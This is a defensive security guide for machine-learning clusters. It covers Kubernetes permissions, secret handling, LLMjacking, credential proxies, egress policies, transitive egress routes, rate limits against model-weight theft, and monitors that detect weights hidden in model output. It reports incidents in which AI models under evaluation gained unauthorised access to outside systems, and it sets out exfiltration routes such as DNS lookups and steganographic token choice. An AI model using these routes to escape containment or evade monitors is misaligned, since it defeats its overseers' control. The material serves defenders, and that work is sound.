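Storage drivers attach disks and file systems to pods, so they usually run a pod on every node. A driver may need to change the record of the node it runs on, but Kubernetes roles can't limit the permission to that node, so the driver's account can change every node's record. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* advises operators to treat everything such an account is allowed to do as available from every node.

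If a driver runs on every node of a 500-node cluster, an intruder can obtain its permissions from any of them. At Hugging Face, one driver could create pods anywhere in the cluster. Operators should remove any permissions the driver doesn't need. For Amazon's disk driver, the setting `node.serviceAccount.disableMutation` removes the permission to change node records, but it also disables a feature that clears taints.

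Some storage tasks need cluster-wide rights, such as creating a disk for whichever pod requests one. Those rights should belong to a separate controller with its own account, running on nodes that run no untrusted jobs. The driver component on each node then needs only the rights to attach disks locally. NetworkPolicy and Pod Security rules add protection, but the operator usually has to exempt a driver from the strictest rules because it must run with high privileges on its host.

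### Researchers who debug live jobs

A researcher debugging a stalled run may want to open a shell in its container with `kubectl exec`. The shell lets her use the job's cloud role and read its tokens, so permission to run `kubectl exec` throughout a namespace gives her the access of every job running there.

Giving a researcher `exec` access to her own jobs adds little to what she can already do, because she could start a new pod under the same service account. It matters when a job can read something she can't, such as customers' conversations. Such jobs should run in a separate namespace, where researchers normally see only logs and metrics. If those aren't enough to diagnose a fault, she can try to reproduce it on a copy of the job with made-up data. If the fault appears only in the live process, she can get `exec` access for two hours.

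Kubernetes can't set an expiry date on a role assignment, so a separate tool has to remove the assignment. Cloud permissions are easier to time-limit. On Google Cloud, the operator can attach a condition such as `request.time < timestamp('2026-12-07T18:00:00Z')`, and the permission stops applying at that time.

### Time-limited and two-person access

Suppose 20 engineers are permanent administrators of a cluster. Together, their accounts have 20 × 168 = 3,360 hours of administrator access a week, all of which a thief could use. If each engineer instead requests two hours of access twice a week, the total is 80 hours, or 2.4% as much. A thief can still wait for the next grant or request one in the engineer's name, so time limits help most against credentials stolen from an idle account.

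EKS makes whoever creates a cluster its permanent administrator by default. AWS's *Identity and Access Management* recommends removing that right and restoring it only in an emergency. If several people share an administrator role, the audit log should include each person's session name. Otherwise, it may record only the role.

Two-person access requires a colleague to approve a request before it takes effect. OpenAI described both this control and time-limited access in June 2024. According to McKay's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, its AccessManager system gave researchers and developers access for a limited time, and access to unreleased model weights needed approval from several people.

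A two-person approval rule fails if an attacker steals two engineers' tokens and uses one to approve the other's request. Approval should require something the attacker can't do with a stolen token, such as touching a physical security key. The rule also works better when requests are rare, because someone who approves 30 a day will soon stop reading them. Access to administrator rights, model weights and signing keys justifies the delay of waiting for approval. For emergencies at night, one person can have an account that works without approval but alerts the whole team as soon as it is used.

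### Whether fine scoping slows research

Researchers often complain that narrow permissions slow them down, and sometimes they are right. Suppose a job on 64 GPUs can read its data, but its role grants write access to the wrong checkpoint path. The job runs for three hours and fails at the first save. At $2 per GPU-hour, that wastes $384 of computing, along with most of an afternoon. After a few such failures, somebody will ask for access to the whole bucket.

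The operator can prevent most of these failures by having the launcher write a small test file to the checkpoint path before it starts the GPUs. A template can also do the scoping: the researcher names a dataset and a run, and the template creates the service account, the role and the link between them. She then waits for a person only when she requests data her team doesn't already have.

The work of maintaining hundreds of roles is a weaker objection than it used to be. In Amazon's older federation method, a role's trust policy typically had room for only four service accounts or clusters. Pod Identity removes that limit. It also labels each set of credentials with its namespace and service account, so teams can share one role and each reach only the data with a matching label. Because access then depends on the labels, the operator has to guard the permission to change them as carefully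 as the data.

Tools such as audit2rbac can generate a Kubernetes role from a log of the requests a program made. This saves work, but the role omits permissions for rare operations that weren't logged, such as recovering from a crash, and includes permissions for any unnecessary requests that were. Someone who knows the program should still review the role.

The complaint is a better argument against slow approvals than against narrow permissions. It also has more force for public data, because giving every researcher read access to public web text adds little security risk, and a separate role for each public dataset would mostly create work. Customers' data, private evaluation sets and model weights warrant narrow roles. McKay reports that OpenAI's design also left room for rapid iteration, but gives no figures on how long its researchers wait for access. An operator can measure the effect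 on its own researchers by logging the time from each request to its approval, along with every job that fails for lack of a permission.

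## Secrets: fewer, shorter-lived and harder to read

A job with a narrow role still has to prove its identity, usually with a secret such as a token or key. Federated identity replaces stored cloud keys with short-lived credentials, but the job may also need an API key for a model provider, a token for a code repository and a password for the experiment tracker.

Secret minimisation aims to hold fewer secrets, shorten the life of each, and limit which people and programs can read it. Achieving one of these aims doesn't achieve the others. A token that expires in an hour is still dangerous if the job prints it in a log that 200 people can read, and a permanent key that only one program can read may still work years after a thief copies it.

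### Where secrets gather in machine learning work

Suppose a researcher's job calls an outside model to grade its answers. She needs only one secret, the provider's API key, but within a few weeks there may be copies in six places:

| Place | How the key gets there | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable | The launcher sets it when the job starts | Usually every program in the container, including installed packages |
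| Notebook | She prints her settings to find a fault, and the file saves the output | Anyone she sends the notebook to |
| Container image | She copies in a settings file and deletes it in a later step, but the earlier layer keeps it | Anyone who can download the image |
| Experiment configuration | The tracker records each run's settings | Everyone who can open the tracker |
| Checkpoint | The training script saves its whole configuration with the weights | Anyone who can download the checkpoint |
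| Log | A failed request prints its headers | Everyone who can read the job's logs |

Keys saved in checkpoints are easy to overlook. A job that saves a checkpoint every hour for 30 days makes 720 copies of the key, and the team may publish the last one with the model.

Ray's guide to token authentication recommends keeping tokens in files instead of environment variables, which other code may read. This helps only a little, since a malicious job may be able to read the file too. In a pod with several containers, the operator can also give the secret only to the container that needs it.

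Developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before, according to *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* by GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets. Commits grew by 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. However, leaks of secrets for AI services rose by 81% to 1,275,105.

GitGuardian found that internal repositories are about six times as likely as public ones to contain secrets. About 28% of incidents began outside repositories, in tools such as Slack and Jira, where people paste keys while fixing urgent problems.

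GitGuardian also analysed data stolen from 6,943 machines by Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages. It found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, or about nine copies of each. Deleting one copy is therefore rarely enough, and the operator has to replace the secret, but should first check whether the job needs it.

### What encryption at rest protects

Kubernetes stores objects called Secrets in etcd, the cluster's database. It encodes them in base64, which anyone can reverse without a key. Kubernetes doesn't encrypt stored Secrets by default, but recommends turning on encryption at rest. Amazon's EKS has encrypted them by default since Kubernetes 1.28, as trackr.live points out.

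This encryption protects against someone who obtains the database's disks or backup files, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Kubernetes security fundamentals part 8*. It does not stop an intruder who has taken over an account with permission to read a Secret, because the API server decrypts the Secret for that account. The intruder at Hugging Face in July 2026 read a signing key this way.

An account without permission to read a Secret may still be able to read it. Anyone who can create a pod in a namespace can have the pod load one of that namespace's Secrets and print it. An intruder with administrator rights on a node can probably read the secrets of every container there, and so can a pod that mounts the right part of the node's file system. Limiting who can read a secret therefore means giving sensitive secrets their own namespace and keeping the pods that use them off nodes that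 run untrusted jobs.

### Signing keys, rotation and revocation

A token issuer signs each token with a private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key. Someone who steals a one-hour token can act as one account, on the services the token names, until it expires. Stealing the private key would let them create tokens for any account and any service, with any expiry date, and the issuer would have no record of those tokens.

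Restricting tokens to one audience doesn't help against a stolen signing key, since the thief can forge a token with whichever audience a service expects. The service can still reject a forged token if its account lacks permission or its lifetime is too long, but the thief can pass both checks by naming an account with more permissions and choosing a shorter lifetime.

Rotating a secret means replacing it with a new one, which doesn't necessarily revoke the old one, or make it stop working. Operators often leave the old signing key valid for a while after rotation so that running jobs can keep using the tokens they already have. Kubernetes' *KEP-740* (2019), a design document on signing service account tokens outside the API server, requires this when a cluster changes its signing method. If the old key was stolen, however, tokens forged with it also keep working until it is revoked.

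Forged tokens may still work after an operator removes the old public key, because many services keep their own copy of the list of trusted keys. Suppose the operator removes the key at 14:00, the storage service refreshes its copy every hour, and the model registry refreshes its copy every 12 hours. Tokens forged with the stolen private key could work at the storage service until 15:00 and at the registry until 02:00 the next morning. The operator can shorten this by making both services reload the list, but first has to know that they keep copies. trackr.live suspects that most companies haven't written down these refresh times.

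Often nobody revokes a leaked secret. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

### Signing without releasing the key

A key management service holds a private key and signs messages on request. AWS creates such keys inside its service, and they never leave it unencrypted, so an intruder who reads every Secret in the cluster won't find the signing key. The service also authenticates, authorises and logs every request, according to AWS's *Perform offline operations with public keys*.

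The program that issues tokens still needs permission to use the key. If that permission has no limits, an intruder who takes over the program can get a valid signature on any token, which trackr.live calls a "signing oracle". Withdrawing the permission prevents new forgeries but doesn't cancel earlier ones, which may not expire for years, so the operator may have to replace the key even though nobody stole it.

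A safer design gives the permission only to a small, separate signing service that checks each token before it asks for a signature. Suppose its rules allow tokens only for running jobs in `team-a`, only for the audience `storage`, and only for an hour:

| Token requested | Unlimited permission to sign | Signing service with rules |
|---|---|---|
| `team-a/finetune-job`, for `storage`, one hour | Sign | Sign |
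| `team-a/finetune-job`, for `storage`, ten years | Sign | Refuse |
| `ops/backup`, for `storage`, one hour | Sign | Refuse |

An intruder in the token issuer can still get the first token and a token for every other running job in `team-a`. The rules keep the intruder out of the rest of the company and make each token expire within an hour.

Kubernetes can use an external signer for its service account tokens, a feature that became stable in version 1.36 in April 2026. Without one, the API server loads its signing key from a file, which anyone with privileged access to the machine can copy. Calling an external signer adds about a millisecond to each token request, plus the time the signer takes. According to the Kubernetes design document, a malicious program with access to the signer could generate tokens, so operators have to restrict which local accounts can connect to it. If the signer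 fails, the cluster can't issue new tokens, and an API server that restarts during the outage won't come back up.

### One key for 500 jobs

Suppose a company runs 500 jobs at once, each with its own dataset. In one design, all the jobs share a static key that can read every dataset, and the operator replaces the key every 90 days. In the other, each job uses its service identity to get a one-hour token for its own dataset and renews the token after 48 minutes.

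If a thief copies the static key at a random moment, it works for another 45 days on average. A job's current token is up to 48 minutes old, so a stolen one works for another 12 to 60 minutes, or 36 on average. The stolen static key therefore works 1,800 times as long on average (45 × 24 × 60 / 36).

This comparison assumes the thief only gets a copy of the credential, for example from a log. An intruder who stays inside the job can keep requesting new tokens, so short lifetimes make no difference until somebody stops the job. After that, the last token expires within an hour, whereas a static key would keep working until the operator replaced it.

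Sharing the key also increases the damage from each leak. If each of the 500 jobs independently has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking its credential in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%. The chance of a leak is the same in both designs, but a leaked token exposes one dataset, while the leaked key exposes 500.

To revoke the static key, the operator has to give 500 jobs a new one, which often means restarting them. If the jobs save a checkpoint every hour, each loses half an hour of work on average. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs 500 jobs × 8 GPUs × 0.5 hours × $2 = $4,000. The operator could let both keys work until the jobs finish, but then the thief would keep access too.

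| | One shared static key | One-hour token per job |
|---|---|---|
| Average misuse of an unnoticed copy | 45 days | 36 minutes |
| Misuse after the operator stops the compromised job | Until the operator revokes the key | At most an hour |
| Datasets exposed | 500 | 1 |
| Jobs to stop or restart | 500 | 1 |
| Computing lost | $4,000 | $8 |

The main drawback of the tokens is that the jobs depend on the token issuer. If the issuer is down for more than 12 minutes, the first jobs lose access to their data.

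### Stolen model access

Even an hour of stolen access to a large model can be expensive. Security researchers call this kind of theft LLMjacking, and Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates the first published cases to mid-2024. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled in 2026. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before they cut off the attackers (Muncaster, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, 2026). These losses are probably not typical, because companies call Mandiant after serious incidents.

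The thieves often sell the access to resellers, which Google calls "LLM Mixers". *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) describes one called Jet Night, which offers unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month. A similar legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. One of Jet Night's suppliers used stolen keys to make more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, and the victim's bill came to nearly $1 million. If those calls account for the whole bill, it grew by roughly $125,000 an hour.

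At that rate, even a one-hour token is worth stealing, so the operator also needs a spending limit that blocks further calls. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) lists spending caps among the report's recommendations, along with per-model quotas and keys that work only for certain models and uses.

Most of the attackers got in with a stolen cloud credential, such as a service account key or an active session token. One group collected keys from public GitHub repositories and tested them with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. Another used a fake sign-up page to trick visitors into pasting data that contained an active access token, which let the group in without a password or second factor.

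Attackers can abuse a cloud's model services even when the victim has no model keys to steal. In several cases, the victim had never used these services, and the attackers turned them on. One attacker repeatedly created service accounts and deleted them soon afterwards, while watching the victim's bill grow. Revoking any one account would have achieved little, because the attacker could create another. The operator has to remove the permission to create accounts, and should deny model services to every role that doesn't need them.

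Some resellers don't need to steal a secret, because they can use model servers that require no key. Between December 2025 and January 2026, decoy servers run by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions from an operation that found exposed AI services, tested them and sold access, according to Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Because the targets were decoys, the figure shows how actively the attackers were searching but not how much they stole.

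### Proxies that add the credential

Many outside services accept only a static key, so the operator can't replace it with one-hour tokens. A credential-adding proxy can at least keep the key out of the job. The job sends its request with a placeholder to the proxy, which runs outside the job, swaps the placeholder for the real key and forwards the request.

Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy of this kind for sandboxes that run AI agents. The key stays on the host, and programs in the sandbox get only a dummy value such as `proxy-managed`. The proxy has to decrypt the job's HTTPS requests to insert the key, so the job must trust a certificate authority that the proxy's operator controls. Programs that accept only the provider's own certificate won't work through the proxy.

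With this arrangement, the job never has the key, so it can't save it in a notebook or checkpoint. The key can still leak back through the service's reply, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. Docker's proxy masks some kinds of secret in replies, but Docker warns that it can't recognise every altered form.

The proxy also makes a shared key easier to replace. In NVIDIA's sandbox system, a new key reaches all sandboxes within about five seconds, and they don't have to be recreated. If the 500 jobs in the earlier example used a proxy like this, the operator could revoke their shared key without restarting them.

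Some proxies restrict what a job can do with the key. fnox, a tool for managing secrets, accepts rules like this one:

```toml
[proxy]
egress = "strict"

[[proxy.rules]]
secret = "GRADER_KEY"
domain = "api.provider.example"
header = "authorization"
methods = ["POST"]
paths = ["/v1/chat/completions"]
```

| Request from the job | Result |
|---|---|
| The training script sends a prompt to `/v1/chat/completions` | The proxy adds the key |
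| A script tries to list the account's keys at `/v1/keys` | The proxy doesn't add the key |
| A script sends the placeholder to another host | The proxy refuses the request |
| A malicious package sends a prompt to `/v1/chat/completions` | The proxy adds the key |

The main weakness, shown in the last row, is that whoever controls the job can use the proxy, just as an intruder in a token issuer can use a key management service. LangChain's *How Auth Proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes* presents it as an advantage that an agent can use an API without being able to read its key. This helps against theft but doesn't prevent misuse from inside the job. Docker's sandboxes have the same limitation with SSH keys, because programs inside can request signatures with a key even though they can't copy it.

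If the job proves its identity to the proxy with a token, an attacker may steal that token instead. 21st.dev's *Security & limits* describes a design in which a stolen token works only at the proxy and only for the credentials assigned to its sandbox. The proxy should also be reachable only from inside the cluster, so that the attacker can't use the token from elsewhere.

The proxy holds the real keys, so it needs the same protection as a gateway. ZenML, which makes software for machine learning pipelines, puts its proxy in a separate container. This keeps the keys away from a careless script, but a program that escapes its own container may be able to read the proxy's memory. If the code is untrusted, the proxy should run on a different machine.

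Each job, like each user of a gateway, should have its own spending limit. If the 500 jobs share only a single limit of $10,000 a day, an intruder in one job could spend all of it and leave the other 499 without a grader.

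## Egress control: what may leave the cluster, to where and how fast

An intruder who has taken over a job usually still needs a connection to the outside. Egress control limits which outside destinations a workload or a whole cluster may connect to and how much data it may send.

The attackers described so far used outgoing connections to fetch malware and instructions, contact mining pools and send out stolen keys. If the compromised machines had been able to reach only the few addresses their work required, the miners would have earned nothing and the keys would probably have stayed inside. It is less certain that this restriction would have protected the hijacked Ray clusters, because the attackers kept their instructions on GitLab, which many operators would have allowed.

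Egress control doesn't stop an intruder from deleting checkpoints or using the GPUs for work inside the cluster. Destination rules also don't block data hidden in the answers a model server sends its customers.

### A default-deny policy

Under a default-deny policy, a workload can open only the connections that somebody has explicitly allowed. Suppose a small fine-tuning job runs in one pod and keeps its data and checkpoints in one bucket, `example-finetune`. It also needs to look up DNS names and install packages from the company's mirror.

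```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: deny-all-egress
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  podSelector: {}
  policyTypes: [Egress]
---
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: finetune-egress
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  podSelector:
    matchLabels:
      app: finetune
  policyTypes: [Egress]
  egress:
    - to:
        - namespaceSelector:
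            matchLabels:
              kubernetes.io/metadata.name: kube-system
          podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              k8s-app: kube-dns
      ports:
        - protocol: UDP
          port: 53
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 53
    - to:
        - ipBlock:
            cidr: 10.0.8.20/32
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 443
    - to:
        - namespaceSelector:
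            matchLabels:
              kubernetes.io/metadata.name: packages
          podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              app: mirror
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
          port: 8081
```

The first policy selects every pod in the namespace and lists no destinations, so it blocks all outgoing connections. The second lets pods with the label `app: finetune` connect to three destinations. A job on eight machines would also need a rule allowing connections between its own pods, and on EKS it may need one for the Pod Identity agent.

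The bucket appears only as the address 10.0.8.20, because Kubernetes policies don't support bucket names. That address belongs to a private endpoint, which connects the company's network to the cloud's storage service.

| Connection the job attempts | Result |
|---|---|
| Package mirror, port 8081 | Allow |
| Storage endpoint, port 443 | Allow |
| Mining pool on the internet | Block |
| Another team's Ray dashboard | Block |
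| Someone else's bucket, through the storage endpoint | Allow |
| Lookup of `onswg4tfoq.attacker.example` | Allow |

The last two rows show ways for data to leave the cluster. In the final row, the first part of the name is the word "secret", encoded using only letters and digits. The cluster's name server has no record of the name, so it queries the server responsible for `attacker.example`, which the attacker runs. One lookup can carry about 140 bytes, or 1.2 gigabytes a day at 100 lookups a second. Sending out a 140-gigabyte model would take nearly four months at that rate, but an API key fits in a single lookup. The operator can prevent this by configuring the name server to reject these jobs' lookups for any name they don't need.

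### Where such policies fail

Standard Kubernetes network policies can allow an external site only by IP address, not by domain name. A package site may sit behind a content delivery network (CDN), a shared set of servers that also carries thousands of other sites, and its addresses can change without notice. An operator who allows the CDN's whole address range also allows traffic to those other sites.

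The policies also work only if the network plugin, the software that connects pods to each other, enforces them. Plugins differ in whether a new policy cuts off connections that are already open, so during an attack, deleting the pod is safer than adding a policy.

Finally, policies only add permissions. Suppose a colleague tries to fix a notebook by creating a policy that lets every pod in `team-a` reach 0.0.0.0/0 on port 443. The fine-tuning job now has internet access too, even though its own policy hasn't changed. Some plugins, such as Cilium and Calico, have their own policy types with explicit deny rules that override any permission. With the standard type, the operator has to restrict who may create policies in the namespace.

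A written policy is weak evidence that a boundary exists. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models under evaluation had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment. A simple test before each evaluation can catch many such mistakes. A pod with the same labels as the evaluation pods tries to reach an outside server that the cluster's operator controls, by name and by address, over both IPv4 and IPv6. If any attempt succeeds, the evaluation doesn't start.

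### Names, proxies and private endpoints

A name-based policy lets the operator allow a hostname such as `api.provider.example` instead of an address. Cilium implements this by watching the replies to a pod's DNS lookups and allowing the addresses they contain, so the policy keeps working when the addresses change. But Cilium still filters by address, so a program may be able to reach another site on the same server.

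An egress proxy checks the domain name itself. The job can reach the internet only through the proxy, which compares each requested name with its list, opens the connection if the name is allowed, and keeps a record. If the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can normally read only the name. To check whether the job is downloading or uploading a file, it has to decrypt the traffic, as the credential-adding proxies do, which also exposes to it every password that passes through.

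Neither method closes the route through someone else's bucket. An attacker can open an account with the same cloud provider and bring its key into the job. The upload then goes to the right service, by name and by address, but to the wrong customer. A policy on the private endpoint can stop this:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Principal": "*",
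      "Action": ["s3:GetObject", "s3:PutObject"],
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-finetune/*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The rule on the endpoint allows requests only to this bucket, no matter whose credentials the job uses, which keeps data from going to strangers' buckets. A matching rule on the bucket can refuse requests that don't come through the endpoint, so someone who copies the job's credentials can't use them from elsewhere to fetch the data.

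OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) describes a combination of these methods. OpenAI's research clusters ran on Kubernetes in Microsoft's Azure cloud, denied egress by default and allowed connections only to listed destinations. OpenAI kept the list short by using private connections to cloud services wherever it could, including to the storage for model weights. It accepted that research sometimes needs exceptions and used other controls to compensate. OpenAI has since changed part of this design, and the post omits the list of destinations, so outsiders couldn't judge how tight the control was. The main gap is that a list of destinations for each workload doesn't show where the permitted services can themselves connect.

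### Transitive egress

Transitive egress is a route out through another service that the workload is allowed to reach. Suppose a company blocks all internet access for an evaluation job, `eval`, but lets it use the package mirror and the experiment tracker. If a note in the tracker contains a link, the tracker uses a page converter to fetch the linked page and adds the text to the note.

| From | To | What the sender can ask for |
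|---|---|---|
| `eval` | Package mirror | A package, by name |
| Package mirror | Public package registry | A package, by name |
| `eval` | Experiment tracker | Storage of a note, including links |
| Experiment tracker | Page converter | The text of a linked page |
| Page converter | Any website | The page at a given address |

The job writes a note with a link to `https://attacker.example/?d=onswg4tfoq`. The tracker passes the link to the converter, which requests the page and so sends the data in the address to the attacker's server. The server's response becomes text in the note, which the job can read, so the attacker can also send instructions back. If each address carries 1,250 bytes and the job writes ten notes a second, about a gigabyte leaves every day. This can happen even though the network policy for `eval` is correct and a connection test from its pod would show no internet access.

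An operator can look for such routes by following the arrows, just as when looking for identities that can take over other identities. An arrow belongs to a route out only if the service passes on something that the sender chose. The mirror is a weaker route out than the converter because it always connects to the same registry. An attacker can publish a malicious package there for the job to install, but has almost no way to read what the job sends. If the mirror could fetch from any address, it would be as dangerous as the converter. When OpenAI's models escaped their isolation in July 2026, their route out included a package service.

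Blocking `eval` from the tracker would close this route, but the company would lose its records of the evaluation. Turning off page fetching in the tracker is better, because few people will miss it. If some do, the converter needs its own default-deny policy, which protects every job that can reach it. In general, each shared service should have an egress policy at least as strict as that of the least trusted workload that uses it. Where that isn't possible, untrusted workloads need a separate copy of the service.

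The operator can split the package mirror in two. The part that jobs contact has no internet access and serves only packages already in its storage. A separate fetcher, which jobs can't contact, downloads approved packages into that storage. If a job requests a missing package, it gets an error, and a person or an automatic check decides whether to add the package. More commonly, the mirror fetches whatever a job requests and keeps a copy. That setup is easier to run and is probably good enough for trusted code, but not for code that a model writes.

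### Allowed sites that host other people's content

An allowlist works best when one party controls everything at an allowed address. That isn't true of code-hosting sites, model hubs, file-sharing services and cloud storage, where anyone can open an account. Allowing `github.com`, for example, would have let through both the Ray attackers' later instructions and the PoeLLM botnet's poem.

Uploads are the more serious problem because a malicious package can use a token for the attacker's own account to push a company's code or data to the attacker's repository. The firewall can't distinguish this from a researcher saving her work. An intruder can also use a model provider's API if it accepts files, uploading the data with their own key and downloading it later from outside the cluster.

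| Rule for a code-hosting site | Fetch malware from it | Upload data to it |
|---|---|---|
| Allow the site's name | Possible | Possible |
| Allow downloads only | Possible | A little, hidden in the addresses requested |
| Allow downloads from the company's own projects only | Only if someone has tampered with a project | As above, but harder for an outsider to read |
| Block the site and copy chosen projects to an internal server | Only if someone has tampered with a project | Not through this site |

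The second and third rules need a proxy that decrypts traffic and parses the site's protocols. The last rule is simpler and suits training jobs, which mostly use a fixed set of projects. For a model provider's API, a proxy can replace whatever key the job sends with the company's own, which prevents an attacker from sending data out through their own account.

Anthropic has had similar difficulties confining its own AI agents. Its *How we contain Claude across products* reports that its engineers have put the most effort into containment, including virtual machines and egress controls. Many of the most surprising security failures also happened there.

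### Limits on volume

Model weights are large, and an operator can use that against a thief. Even if every rule about destinations fails, the weights need time to leave. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, and dividing by the speed of the connection gives the time:

| Limit on outgoing traffic | Time for 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
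| 32 megabits per second | 2.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

The limit can't be lower than the rate at which the cluster has to send data. A serving cluster that produces a million tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, sends 4 megabytes (32 megabits) a second, or a terabyte of text every 2.9 days. A limit of 10 megabits per second would cut off most of its customers. A training cluster sends out little more than logs and metrics, so 1 megabit per second may be enough.

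The rate limit has to apply to the cluster's total traffic. If an operator limits each of 1,000 machines to 10 megabits per second, together they can still send 10 gigabits per second, enough to transfer a terabyte in 13 minutes. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) describes this kind of theft, in which each of 10,000 servers leaks a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react.

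A limit on speed also leaves room for theft whenever customer traffic is below its peak. Suppose the serving cluster needs its full 32 megabits per second at peak times but averages 300,000 tokens a second. Customers then receive 104 gigabytes a day, while the limit allows 346. A thief can use the remaining 242 gigabytes without slowing anyone down and steal a terabyte in about four days. If the operator adds a daily budget of 120 gigabytes, the thief has only 16 gigabytes a day, and stealing a terabyte takes about two months. The drawback is that on an unusually busy day, somebody has to decide whether to raise the budget or turn customers away.

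Sending less data for the same answers allows a tighter limit. A server can send each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 as 17 bits instead of 4 bytes, which nearly halves the traffic. Compression can reduce it much further, because text is predictable, unlike weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) proposes letting the most capable model only answer short questions from a weaker model, which writes the full text for the customer. The stronger model's servers could then have a far stricter limit, though quality would presumably suffer somewhat. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) suggests generating images and speech on separate machines, so that the machines with the language model's weights send out only text.

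Anthropic adopted limits of this kind in May 2025 as part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, the stricter set it applies to more dangerous models. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes them as "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other new controls. Anthropic expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an intruder who had compromised a large part of its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. One early benefit was that engineers had to find out what data was leaving and why.

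In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic no longer called the limits preliminary and put them first among ten notable controls for weights. It claimed only that they make theft slower and easier to detect. The limits were still among the ten controls in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the next report. But Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten, without indicating which. Anthropic's descriptions from May 2025 and February 2026 don't give the speed it allows, so outsiders can't tell whether a terabyte would take hours or months to leave.

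### Compression

A thief doesn't need every bit of the weights. Companies commonly serve models at half or a quarter of their original size, with little loss of quality. An operator should therefore divide the times above by at least four. At 10 megabits per second, a terabyte model then takes 2.3 days to copy out instead of 9.3.

Brown and colleagues argue that thieves can compress much further, because a stolen model doesn't have to run efficiently straight away. The thief can repair it afterwards with additional training. They estimate the time *T* for a theft through a public model service as

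T = (M × c) / (E × N × s).

*M* is the size of the model in bits, and *c* is the fraction left after compression. *E* is the number of bits the average user receives each day, *N* is the number of accounts the thief controls, and *s* is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. In the paper's example, the model has 1.8 trillion parameters, or 28.8 trillion bits. The thief has 200,000 accounts, hides data in a tenth of the output and compresses the weights 32-fold. With an assumed 0.1% chance of detection each day, the chance of going undetected for *T* days and succeeding is 0.999^T.

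| What users receive | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days, 0.2% success | 188 days, 83% success |
| Text and one image a day | 118 days, 89% success | 3.7 days, 99.6% success |

Sending one image a day shortens the theft more than the compression does, which supports keeping image generation away from the weights. The success rates depend heavily on the assumed chance of detection, which stays the same however much the thief sends. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this fixed chance as a limitation.

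The evidence for 32-fold compression of model weights is thin. A 1.5-billion-parameter model, compressed about 14-fold and then trained on a billion tokens, fell only from 56.5 to 54.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. At 28-fold, it fell to 48.4. A 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 11-fold, though it had only a twentieth as much training to recover. The researchers suspect that larger models compress better, because a 70-billion-parameter model's weights changed little even at 160-fold, but they didn't test whether that compressed model still worked. A prudent operator might plan for about 10-fold compression and treat 32-fold as a warning.

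They also tried making weights harder to compress, which raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10%. A hidden watermark that records when and where a copy of the weights was in use worked better. It survived ordinary further training, but they didn't test deliberate attempts to remove it. A watermark can help trace a theft only after the weights have been taken.

### Slow leaks

An attacker willing to move slowly can stay under any limit on outbound data by hiding the model's weights in ordinary answers. A language model often has several plausible next words, and a compromised server can encode data in its choice among them. The answers still read normally, so filters that check for strange text miss the hidden data.

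Rinberg and colleagues propose checking the model's word choices. A model server picks words using pseudorandom numbers generated from a starting value, the seed. A trusted second server can repeat the calculation with the same seed and should get the same words. Small rounding differences between machines cause occasional mismatches, so a thief can hide data only among those. In the researchers' best result, hidden data made up less than 0.5% of the output. At that rate, stealing a terabyte through a service that sends a terabyte a day would take over 200 days instead of one.

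It is difficult to decide when mismatches should set off an alarm. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, applied the earlier classification by raising an alarm at the first word it marked as dangerous. On four models, this rule flagged nearly every stream of honest answers and missed every attack by a thief who didn't know the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time, so these results show only that one way of using their method fails.

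The replacement keeps a running score. Rounding errors mostly cause mismatches when two words were almost tied, so a mismatch between words that were far apart is more suspicious. After each answer, the score rises if such mismatches occur more often than in known honest traffic and falls otherwise. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the traffic still resembles the honest sample. The monitor caught every simulated thief who lacked the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers.

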